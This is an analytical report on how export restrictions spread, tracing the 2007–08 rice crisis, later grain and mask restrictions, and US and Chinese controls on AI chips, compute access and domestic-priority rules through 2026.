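These calculations show how much barriers changed, but not why. Giordani and colleagues studied monthly records of 281 measures on 33 food products and found that governments were more likely to act when others already had. A simple correlation between prices and restrictions would prove little, because high prices lead to restrictions, which raise prices further. Giordani and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, which are outside events that should directly affect only one of the two.

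The study used rainfall in each crop's three largest producing countries as an instrument for prices. For trade policy, it used approaching elections in the main trading countries, on the theory that governments then listen more to farmers, who dislike export restrictions. It also used WTO complaints about health and safety rules for related products.

Giordani and colleagues' estimates for staple foods imply that when other countries' trade measures cover one more percentage point of world trade in a product, a given government becomes about 0.46 percentage points more likely to have its own. The response is stronger among large exporters (0.56) than among large importers (0.37). If every country responded at the average rate, the multiplier would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.46), or about 1.9. Giordani and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it is rough because their data record whether a measure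 exists but not how severe it is.

They also estimated that each additional percentage point of trade covered by such measures raised a staple's price, relative to its normal level, by 1.1 to 2.8 percent. The range comes from different definitions of normal, such as the average of the previous three years or a longer historical average. Coverage varied widely between products and months, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, and an increase of that size was associated with a price rise of 22 to 56 percent. Giordani, Rocha and Ruta (2012) estimated an effect of 1.1 percent per point in *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Export Policy*, an earlier version of the paper that covered only export restrictions.

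The evidence that governments reacted to each other is more convincing than the price estimate. The complaints about health rules are a doubtful instrument for the effect of policy on prices. Giordani and colleagues reason that such rules can shift demand toward similar products, and that governments react to the price rise they expect for those products. That shift in demand would raise prices even if no government restricted trade, so the estimate may attribute some of the increase to trade policy. The data also omit import and export subsidies, and they begin in 2008, after much of that crisis's price rise had happened.

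### What the price gaps measure

A gap between domestic and world prices can widen even when no government acts at the border. Martin and Minot examined 46 domestic prices of wheat, flour and bread in 19 countries. In the 20 series with the strongest link to the world market, only 15 percent of a change in the world price had reached domestic buyers after one month, about half after six months and two-thirds after a year. They interpret the delay mainly as policymakers phasing in a politically difficult change, but slow-moving retail prices and fixed transport costs would produce much the same pattern.

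The latest estimates suggest that much of the insulation of domestic prices did not come from recorded border measures. *Trade policies and the transmission of international to domestic prices*, by Hoffmann, Kastens and colleagues, allows the link between domestic and world prices to change once the world price passes a threshold. In a typical wheat series, the domestic price moved by about 90 cents for each dollar of change in the world price below the threshold, which was usually between $250 and $300 a tonne, and by about 50 cents above it. For rice, median transmission was usually 0.5 or more, but fell as low as 0.25 when prices peaked. The published version, *Food Price Crises and the Insulation of Domestic Grain Markets*, confirms that transmission weakened in many countries in 2007–08 and 2022.

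Hoffmann and colleagues then checked whether a government had changed its border policy in the three months before each switch. Restrictive measures preceded 13 of 55 switches among wheat exporters and 3 of 38 among rice exporters. Among rice importers, tariff cuts or similar steps preceded 8 of 206. They conclude that governments must also have used price controls, releases from public stocks and other domestic tools. The database they searched misses some measures, including orders to a state trading agency to sell imported grain at a loss, so border policy probably played a larger role than these counts suggest.

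India's record in 2020–22 fits this finding. India was already the largest contributor to the insulation effect before the invasion, but it did not ban wheat exports until May 2022, so something other than the ban must have kept Indian prices down before then. Ukraine was among the ten largest contributors after the invasion because the war closed its ports and trapped grain inside the country. The formula counts this as insulation, although no Ukrainian policy caused it.

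Why buyers are shielded from price rises makes little difference to the world price, since they keep eating as much either way. But calling the whole effect "trade policy" overstates both what export bans and tariff cuts did and what an agreement limited to those measures could prevent.

The domestic price data are weakest for the years of the 2008 spike. For developing countries, Martin and Anderson extrapolated from the 2004 price gaps using farm price indexes and the export prices of one grade of Thai rice and of Canadian wheat. Some countries had no usable domestic prices. The figures for Africa, where coverage is thin, are the least reliable.

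The assumption that demand is equally elastic everywhere matters less for rice than for wheat. If all countries change their trade barriers in the same proportion, elasticities cancel out of the calculation, and the countries that eat most of the world's rice came close to doing this in 2008. For wheat, Asian countries insulated their markets and other regions mostly did not. If Asian consumers are more sensitive to price than others, shielding them prevented more of the world's adjustment than the formula assumes, and the true price effect was larger than estimated; if they are less sensitive, it was smaller.

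The assumption of fixed supply is harder to defend over the three years from 2005 to 2008, when farmers could plant more. But Martin and Minot point out that most countries' shares of world wheat production and consumption are similar. Allowing farmers to respond would therefore change each country's weight in the average very little.

Simulations can drop both assumptions. Bouët and Laborde (2012) simulated export taxes in a food crisis to study the cost of governments acting without coordination. Jensen and Anderson (2017) modelled the 2006–08 price surge with different elasticities of supply and demand in each market. Martin and Minot report that Jensen and Anderson found broadly the same magnification of world prices as Martin and Anderson. This agreement supports the simpler formula, but it cannot correct errors in the domestic price data.

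## How grain export bans spread and stopped

Annual averages don't show the order in which governments acted. *Rice Crisis Forensics* (Slayton, 2009) reconstructs that order almost day by day for the rice crisis of 2007–08. The benchmark export price, for a premium Thai white rice called 100% B, tripled from $335 a tonne in October 2007 to more than $1,000 in April 2008. Even in the 1973–74 crisis, it did not double within six months.

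### A panic without a bad harvest

Poor harvests do not explain the rise in rice prices in 2008. Dawe and Slayton, in a chapter of Prakash's *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets* (2011), report that world rice output grew by 1.1 percent in 2006/07 and 2.9 percent the year after. Stocks had held steady at about 18 percent of annual use for three years. World trade in the first four months of 2008 was a fifth larger than a year earlier, yet importers bid the price up by more than 150 percent in those months.

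Rice stocks grew even in countries that were restricting exports. Over the 2007/08 season they rose by 14 percent in India, 45 percent in Vietnam and 80 percent in Egypt, according to *Factors Behind the Rise in Global Rice Prices in 2008* (Childs and Kiawu 2009), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Some of that rice would have been exported without the restrictions, but world stocks rose as well. Among the major importers, only Bangladesh had especially tight supplies, after floods and a cyclone.

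### India and Vietnam withdraw

Bad weather damaged India's 2006 wheat crop, and the country imported 6.7 million tonnes of wheat, its most in over 30 years. Between May and September 2007 the world wheat price rose by 67 percent, and Indian elections were approaching. The government decided to import less wheat and keep more of its rice in the country.

On 9 October 2007 India, which had been supplying about 17 percent of the world rice market, banned exports of all rice except basmati, a premium fragrant type. Three weeks later it replaced the ban with a minimum export price of $425 a tonne, $100 above the price of comparable Pakistani rice, and then kept raising the minimum. By February 2008 the price of Thai rice had risen 43 percent in four months, to $481 a tonne.

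Traders were reacting mainly to the rice supply they expected to lose. India still shipped over 2.5 million tonnes of non-basmati rice between October and March. Slayton thinks many exporters evaded the official minimum price by signing contracts at that price and repaying buyers the difference. But no one knew how long the restrictions would last, and buyers had to look elsewhere.

Vietnam was little help. It had filled its export quota in July. It typically does so by late summer, then sells nothing new until the spring harvest. But its state trading company, Vinafood 2, sold the Philippines more rice in December and January than it could deliver on time. The government reopened exports in mid-January, then stopped new sales again on 5 February, fearing that a cold spell had ruined crops in the north.

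The cold delayed the northern harvest but did not badly reduce it, and the main southern harvest set a record. The government still kept the ban until June. Slayton also gives a commercial motive: Vinafood 2 still had to buy rice it had already sold, and the ban kept other exporters from competing for that rice.

### The Philippine tenders

Vietnam delivered only about 321,000 of the 622,000 tonnes it had promised the Philippines for the first quarter. In early February the National Food Authority, the Philippine state importer, had eight days' supply left instead of its usual fifteen. Private traders held ample stocks and farmers were about to harvest a record dry-season crop, so the country as a whole was not short. The government responded with a series of very large public tenders.

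| Date | Tonnes the Philippines sought | Price it paid for Vietnamese rice, delivered | Price of the same grade in Ho Chi Minh City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2007 | 500,000 | $410 | $328 |
| 29 January 2008 | 550,000 | $481 | $346 |
| 11 March | 550,000 | $716 | $408 |
| 17 April | 500,000 | $1,200 | $447 |
| 5 May | 675,000 | no purchase | $513 |
| Mid-June, direct sale | 600,000 | about $935 | $476 |

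Slayton compiled the prices, which are per tonne for a cheap grade of rice with 25 percent broken grains. The gap between the two prices was $82 in December, roughly the cost of loading, freight and financing, and $753 by April. Over those months, the price of Vietnamese rice rose 36 percent in Ho Chi Minh City and nearly tripled for Vietnam's biggest foreign customer.

The export ban caused part of that gap by keeping rice inside Vietnam and reducing the number of sellers. The way the Philippines bought rice widened the gap. In March the authority accepted every offer, even though they were about $150 above the spot price. Nine days before the April tender, the president announced another for May, so sellers knew the Philippines would soon be buying again.

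Slayton also found that the exporters' receipts, freight and financing left about $90 a tonne of the April price unexplained, so panic may not have been the only reason the government paid so much. The four tenders brought in about 1.6 million tonnes in four months, compared with 1.8 million in all of 2007. One official told Slayton that the government meant to import more than it needed in 2008 so that it could import little in the year before a presidential election.

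### Imitation and hoarding

Several exporters tightened their restrictions at the end of March. Vietnam extended its ban on the 25th. Cambodia announced a two-month ban on the 26th, and on the 27th Egypt banned exports until October while India raised its minimum price to $1,000 a tonne. On the 28th Thailand's commerce minister advised farmers not to hurry to sell, saying the price would reach $1,000 by June. Timmer reports in *What are grain reserves worth?* that Thai prices jumped by $75 a tonne that day. India went back to an outright ban on 1 April.

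Some of these measures had little effect on supply. Cambodia exported only about 350,000 tonnes a year, had probably shipped most of that before its ban, and exempted the provinces bordering Vietnam within two weeks. In late April the press reported that Brazil had banned exports. The measure covered only government stocks, but Dawe and Slayton think most buyers never heard the correction.

Meanwhile, importers and private holders were trying to build stocks. Malaysia planned to raise its reserve from two weeks' supply to three months'. Philippine police raided warehouses to find speculators, and many rice mills reportedly shut because their owners feared being jailed for holding even normal stocks. When news of the April tender reached Vietnam, local traders rushed to buy, and rice disappeared from the markets of Ho Chi Minh City, where prices doubled in two days.

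Timmer argues that rice is unusually prone to this kind of panic because small farmers, traders and households hold so much of it in stocks that no one counts. Only about 7 percent of the world's rice is traded internationally. If everyone who eats rice bought one extra week's supply, that would be about 2 percent of annual consumption, or more than a quarter of a year's world trade. Most people would buy the extra rice from local shops, but governments that saw the shelves emptying would have a reason to import more or export less.

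Thailand, the largest rice exporter, never restricted sales. *The World Food Crisis and the Strategies of Asian Rice Exporters* puts its share of world trade at 30 percent. It exported 11.7 million tonnes in the year to September 2008, about 3 million more than its recent average. Its government relied on farmers' votes and raised the support price it paid them, so high prices were less of a political threat there than in India. Thailand still added to the alarm. One minister talked of export limits, the prime minister proposed a cartel of rice exporters and withdrew the idea a week later, and the government kept almost all of its own 2.1 million tonnes of rice in storage.

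### Rice that never left Japan

The panic ended in May, before any large new supply reached the market. On 5 May the Philippine tender failed. The authority had demanded a guarantee signed by the seller's head of state, and the only bid, from Vinafood 2, came without one. The Philippines then indicated that it might not buy again until the autumn.

Japan was holding about 1.5 million tonnes of imported rice that it did not want but had bought to meet its WTO commitments. It needed American consent to re-export the rice grown in the United States. On 9 May Slayton and Timmer published a proposal to release the rice, arguing that this would burst a speculative bubble and encourage China and Thailand to sell rice from their stocks too. Within five days American officials had indicated that they would not object.

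Rice futures in Thailand fell by 29 percent between 13 May and 3 June. Export prices peaked in the second half of May and then declined. In June Japan promised to release more than 300,000 tonnes of rice, the Philippines arranged to buy directly from Vietnam, and Vietnam lifted its ban. By mid-December Thai rice cost $515.

Japan never shipped the rice it had promised. Its rice aid exports in 2008 were less than 117,000 tonnes, the lowest since 1997. The price therefore fell because traders' expectations changed, though it is hard to say which news changed them. KUNC's *How Fear Drove World Rice Markets Insane* (2011), a public-radio report, credits the announcement about Japan. That account draws on Timmer, who had lobbied for the release with Slayton, and the two also wrote much of the later history of the crisis. The withdrawal of the world's largest importer, only eight days before Washington's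 signal, could have had much the same effect.

Prices then kept falling because farmers in Vietnam, Thailand and Pakistan had planted more rice, African importers had already bought heavily, and freight rates collapsed. In Vietnam the price of unmilled rice dropped from $340 a tonne in mid-May to below $188 by the end of October, so farmers who had planted expecting high prices had to sell after prices had fallen.

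India was much slower to reopen exports than it had been to close them. Officials first wanted to see the monsoon, then the size of the harvest, then lower inflation. By the end of 2008 the government held 35.4 million tonnes of grain, against a target of 20 million, and the ban was still in force in November 2009. The ban had not kept rice cheap at home either. In July 2008 Indian retail prices were 27 percent higher than a year earlier, which Slayton attributes largely to the higher prices the government was paying farmers.

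### Russia in 2010 and India in 2022–23

Wheat export restrictions also spread from country to country in 2007–08. When Ukraine limited its exports, its customers turned to Russia and Kazakhstan. World stocks were low, and by early 2008 both countries had restricted exports themselves. The same region produced a larger shock in 2010, but fewer exporters responded with restrictions of their own. Drought and fires cut Russia's wheat harvest by about a third, and on 5 August the government announced a ban on grain exports from the middle of the month. Chicago wheat futures, which had been below $5 a bushel in June, closed near $8 on the day of the announcement.

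Ukraine, whose harvest had also suffered, introduced export quotas in October. Kazakhstan, the United States, Canada, Australia and the European Union kept selling wheat, probably because the United States had begun the season with its largest wheat stocks in more than twenty years, so importers such as Egypt could find other sellers. Wheat still remained expensive through the winter because other supplies did not fully replace the missing Russian grain. Russia lifted the ban in July 2011, when the next harvest was coming in.

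India's rice restrictions of 2022–23 could have done more damage than those of 2007, because the country by then supplied about 40 percent of world exports. In September 2022 it banned exports of broken rice and put a 20 percent duty on most white rice. On 20 July 2023 it banned exports of non-basmati white rice, and in August it added a duty on parboiled rice and a minimum price for basmati. The government cited food prices at home, although its rice stocks were well above target. The price of Thai rice rose by about a fifth in three weeks, to around $650 a tonne, the highest since 2008.

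A few governments followed within weeks. The United Arab Emirates suspended re-exports, Russia extended an existing rice ban, and Myanmar announced a short restriction. None of them was a big enough exporter to frighten importers as Vietnam had in 2008. This time Vietnam exported a record amount for the year, and Thailand also kept exporting. India continued to sell parboiled rice, about a third of its usual exports, and granted quotas of white rice to governments that asked for them. Importers could therefore still find sellers, and no large importer publicly bid far above the market price, as the Philippines had.

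India lifted the white-rice ban in September 2024 but set a minimum export price of $490 a tonne, which it dropped a month later. It allowed broken-rice exports again in March 2025. Thai rice fell below $400 a tonne during 2025. Reopening took more than a year, even though the stocks that eventually justified it were already large when the ban began.

Governments treated medical goods similarly in 2020, but factories could respond far faster than farms. In early March Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment, and France requisitioned masks. By late April about 80 countries and customs territories had introduced export restrictions, mostly on medical supplies, by the WTO's count. Chinese factories had already raised mask output from about 20 million a day in early February to more than 100 million by the end of the month. The European Union let its export licensing scheme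 lapse in late May. New production was the main reason the mask shortage ended, but ventilators, which need many specialised parts, took longer.

### Four marks of a spiral

Governments in a spiral of export restrictions justify them by citing a shortage at home. The claim can be true, as it was for Russia in 2010. It is more suspicious when the country's own stocks are rising, as they were in India and Vietnam in 2008. Public stock figures can show whether the shortage is real, though usually only after some delay.

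Another sign that export bans are spreading is that countries copy each other within weeks, and the clearest example is the last days of March 2008. The effect depends on how much the imitators sell. Vietnam exported enough rice that its restrictions could both frighten buyers and leave them short, while those of Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates could do little more than frighten them.

The most useful warning sign is a country buying more than it normally needs, because anyone can compare the amount it tenders for with its usual imports, and the price it accepts with the spot price. In March 2008, when its own harvest was about to begin, the Philippines sought more rice than it usually imported and accepted prices above the spot price. Heavy buying after a crop failure, as in Bangladesh that year, does not count as a warning sign.

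The last sign of panic is that the price collapses once people see that stocks exist, before any of those stocks have moved. This comes too late to be a warning, but it helps to distinguish panic from real scarcity. Rice prices collapsed this way in May 2008, but wheat prices did not in 2010–11, when buyers had to wait for another harvest. Masks did not fit the pattern either, since they became plentiful in 2020 because factories made more of them.

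### What case histories leave uncertain

A chronology shows only the order of events, and several possible causes were changing at the same time in 2008. Childs and Kiawu give much weight to the dollar, the currency used for most rice trade, which fell to a new low against the euro in April as rice prices spiked. Oil is less likely to have triggered the collapse in rice prices, because oil prices kept rising until July, after rice prices had begun to fall. Governments may also have restricted exports at about the same time because they all faced rising food prices, rather than because they copied one another.

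Headey (2010), in *Rethinking the global food crisis*, examined monthly exports of rice from Thailand and of wheat, maize and soybeans from the United States, and found that large surges in export volumes came before the surges in price. The 2011 journal version makes an exception for soybeans. That order fits the view that displaced and frightened buyers pushed prices up. But importers who foresaw a price rise for some other reason would also have bought early, so the timing alone does not show that panic buying caused the rise.

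The hoarding is mostly an inference. Dawe and Slayton concede that the stock data show no large build-up during the crisis. The figures are annual and of poor quality, and few traders would report their stocks honestly to a government that was threatening hoarders with life in prison. This explanation for the missing build-up is plausible, but it would be hard to disprove.

Histories of a crisis also concentrate on the governments that acted. Of 81 developing countries surveyed, 25 banned or taxed food exports in 2008, according to IIM Ahmedabad's *Global Food Price Shocks and Trade Policy* (2023). Some of the other 56 had little food to export, but others faced the same prices and left trade alone, and a chronology of bans cannot explain why. Giordani and colleagues' statistical study includes countries that left trade alone, but it does not cover India's first move in 2007.

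## What governments have done with chips and compute since 2022

Governments have restricted chip exports since 2022 mainly for security reasons. The United States began limiting sales to keep China from using accelerators for military purposes, less than two months before ChatGPT set off the rush to buy them. A larger supply of chips would therefore not have ended the controls. In 2008, by contrast, rice exporters restricted sales abroad to protect consumers at home, and slowly lifted the restrictions once supplies looked safe. Since 2025, American regulators have also begun to protect domestic chip supply by requiring sellers to serve American buyers first as a condition of some sales to China.

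### American controls and the replies to them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell China any accelerator above a performance limit, and officials would normally refuse the licence. Nvidia then designed slower versions of its chips that fell just under the limit. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to cover those versions.

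The controls also cover chips made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan counts as American for licensing purposes if TSMC used American technology to make it, and every leading fab uses American technology. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which comes from South Korea.

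Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for advanced chips even when the chips are delivered to a data centre outside China. BIS restated this requirement on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Japan and the Netherlands followed the American lead in 2023. Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July, and the Netherlands restricted exports of some of ASML's machines from September. Both acted after months of American persuasion, not in response to a shortage. China retaliated by requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, from August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced the HBM controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. It suspended that ban in November 2025 as part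 of a trade truce.

### A cap on most of the world

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion Rule), published in January 2025, would have limited how much compute most countries could buy. It required a licence for advanced accelerators sold anywhere in the world and for the weights, or learned parameters, of some unpublished AI models, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The official reason was again security. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS described the controls as necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests.

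The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. More than 120 countries in between faced national caps, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The standard cap for 2025 to 2027 was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading accelerator of 2023. Some buyers could exceed the cap through special authorisations, and small orders did not count towards it. The capped countries included Switzerland and some members of the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal.

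American cloud companies faced limits too. To qualify for a general authorisation, they had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one capped country. The limits would have affected where compute was located more than who owned it, since an American company that reached its limit in Malaysia, for example, would have had to put any further compute in another country.

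None of this took effect. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Chip companies and allied governments had protested. The caps therefore did not directly change where chips went, though by Egan's account they showed other governments that Washington could ration compute. Any effect on hoarding came from those governments' fear of such rationing.

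### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The current American rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), replaces worldwide caps with controls on Chinese users and on a few countries through which chips might reach them. Its first part covers renting. BIS had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling access to computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an accelerator could therefore rent one in a third country, as the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

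An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives such a company a "significant" amount of compute. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, as do about 330 of the newer B200s. The clusters that train leading models are much larger, with tens of thousands of accelerators or more.

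Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold also applies to linked data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. It still applies if an owner first rents to permitted customers and later switches to Chinese ones. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not consider them a comparable threat.

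The second part requires licences for advanced accelerators sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips delivered there might end up in China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also restored older licence requirements for groups of countries that include the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

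There is some evidence that chips have been diverted to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says that American policymakers are scrutinising Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers take computers containing Nvidia chips into China. This evidence supports a control on diversion, but it doesn't show that the risk is equal in all five countries.

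Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, need no licence in the five countries as long as the seller reports the shipments. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company or ministry would have to apply for one and wait. When accelerators are scarce, the local buyer could lose its place in the queue during that wait, even if BIS eventually grants the licence. BIS does not cite a shortage as a reason for this difference in treatment, but the effect on a local buyer resembles that of a domestic-priority rule.

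A third part applies to companies that design their own accelerators. Fabs must presume that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre accelerators needing a licence unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to rebut that presumption for designers in places that face a licence requirement. This would make it harder for a country in that position to avoid the controls by designing a chip at home and having TSMC make it.

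The rule also repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights. Gayed therefore presents it as deregulation, in an investment newsletter article that also suggests Nvidia's shares as an investment. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it as a tightening in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The new rule is far looser for most of the world than the Diffusion Rule as written, but it is stricter than what officials were enforcing the day before, because they had never applied the caps.

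In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS gave security as the motive for the rule and added that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology. (An executive order now requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Singapore's reply was conciliatory. Its government called the country a trusted business hub, said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and began reviewing the rule with American officials, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*.

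Singapore has good reason to cooperate, because BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. Similar pressure had already led Malaysia, in July 2025, to start requiring a permit to export or tranship advanced accelerators of American origin. That measure is meant to help enforce American export controls and does not reserve any chips for Malaysian users.

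Congress may soon put tighter export limits into law. By 3 December 2026, its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, giving those governments 150 days to align their own controls. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the next foreign restrictions will result from the US deadline, regardless of Dutch or Japanese chip supplies.

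### Serving buyers at home first

American politicians first tried to write a domestic priority into law with the GAIN AI Act, introduced by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana. It would have given American buyers a right of first refusal on advanced chips before they could be exported. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) applies this right only to licences for countries of concern and countries under a comprehensive American arms embargo, which would cover sales to China but not to France. Supporters sometimes described the bill as covering all foreign sales.

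The Senate voted 77 to 20 in October 2025 to pass the defence bill containing the act, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported. The House version did not include the act. In early December negotiators left it out of the final bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025), so the right of first refusal never became law.

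In *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the act on the grounds that chips were scarce and important enough that Americans should not have to wait while sellers supplied a rival, and compared accelerators to jet engines. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that Microsoft also supported the act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Microsoft and Nvidia both had a commercial interest, since Microsoft buys enormous numbers of accelerators and would have faced fewer rivals for them, while Nvidia would have lost some freedom to choose its customers.

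Nvidia argued that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company had never deprived American customers in order to serve others. If that was true, the bill would have added little but paperwork for Nvidia, except that customers with a right to buy first can always ask for more. The White House also opposed the bill, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Banks later told the Senate that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it.

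A better objection than Nvidia's is that giving American buyers priority over Chinese ones would have freed few chips, because export controls already kept the most powerful accelerators out of China. It would still have given other governments a precedent for doing the same with memory or chipmaking machines, which American companies depend on.

The idea came back within six weeks. On 15 January 2026 BIS issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which said it would review sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users.

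The exporter must also keep total shipments of a product, such as the H200, to China and Macau to no more than half of what it has shipped to American users. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. BIS justified the regulation on grounds of both scarcity and rivalry, saying it wanted to protect the foundry capacity available for American chips and to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

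In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the chips are made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing. The government therefore charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes. Economically, the tariff works much like the export taxes that grain-exporting countries used, because it applies to chips that will be re-exported and exempts those meant for American data centres.

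Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so the tariff raises no money from them. Nvidia did earn $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its most recent quarter. The January rule is the clearest American example of domestic priority, but for now it affects little trade. It also loosened an earlier restriction, whereas the export quotas and minimum prices of 2007–08 mostly restricted trade that had been open.

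China may be giving domestic buyers priority for memory chips without a published rule. Press reports describe officials steering the country's main memory makers, CXMT (which makes DRAM) and YMTC (which makes flash memory), toward Chinese buyers, and CXMT turning foreign customers away. An official instruction would count as a domestic-priority rule, but a company would also turn foreign customers away if domestic contracts already filled its production lines, so the refusals alone don't prove that officials ordered them. CXMT is much smaller than Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, so its refusals would hurt particular customers more than the world market.

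China has also campaigned against domestic hoarding of memory chips. The campaign responds to a shortage but does not restrict exports. If it brings speculative stocks to market, it will temporarily increase supply. It could also backfire, as the Philippine warehouse raids did in 2008.

The fastest exchange of restrictions so far involved much simpler chips. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned, Dutch-based company that makes basic components for cars. The government used a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency, and cited fears that production and know-how would leave Europe. Four days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's output. Carmakers in several countries warned of stoppages within weeks. China then began allowing exempted shipments, and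 the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

Both governments worried about losing access to supplies, and each made the other's access worse. But they were retaliating in a dispute over one company, and other chip-producing countries did not start closing their markets. Few companies outside the car industry needed to rush for alternatives, and the two governments could end most of the disruption by negotiating. In the rice crisis, an agreement between any two governments would still have left many frightened buyers in the market.

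Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has asked the American government to intervene in the chip shortage. The chairman of SK Group, the Korean conglomerate that controls SK Hynix, has warned that governments will press one another for chips. Neither the request nor the warning is a restriction, but they suggest how the practice of putting domestic buyers first could spread in the memory market. The United States and China both have large memory buyers, and South Korea has two of the three leading suppliers. If one government secured a promise of priority from a Korean supplier, another would have a reason to demand the same.

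### Buying and storing

Many more governments are buying compute for national use than are restricting exports. Most buyers have announced far more compute than they have installed, and the official figures measure different things. The table lists major programmes as governments and suppliers announced them in 2024 and 2025.

| Buyer | Announcement | Date | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
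| European Union | Up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 accelerators | April 2025 | A plan, with a €20 billion fund |
| India | About 38,000 accelerators for subsidised use | Late 2025 | Chips offered by private providers |
| South Korea | 50,000 accelerators for public programmes | October 2025 | Planned purchases over several years |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion in support for chips and AI | November 2024 | Public support up to fiscal year 2030 |
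| United Arab Emirates | Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year | May 2025 | A preliminary understanding with Washington |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for one company in each country | November 2025 | American export authorisation |

Not all of these numbers describe government stockpiles. Under India's national programme, the ministry approved private companies to supply accelerators and then subsidised researchers and start-ups that rented them. The subsidy increases demand from Indian users, but the government doesn't keep the chips in reserve. They stay in commercial data centres, where other customers can use any spare capacity.

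South Korea's purchase is part of a larger deal, announced in October 2025, under which Nvidia would supply the country with more than 260,000 accelerators. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the internet company Naver would take about four-fifths of them, so counting the whole deal as sovereign compute would make the state look about five times as large a buyer as it is. Japan also subsidises private cloud companies to buy accelerators, but most of the ¥10 trillion is for chip manufacturing and other support rather than compute. Spending on chip factories eventually increases supply, so it should not count as hoarding.

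The European plan is the largest in the table that does not depend on a special American authorisation. Five gigafactories with 100,000 accelerators each would hold half a million, about twenty times as many as the roughly 24,000 in Jupiter, the German supercomputer that opened in September 2025. By October 2025 the Commission had also selected 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to public supercomputers. Until the gigafactories place firm orders, they can affect other buyers only by changing what suppliers expect.

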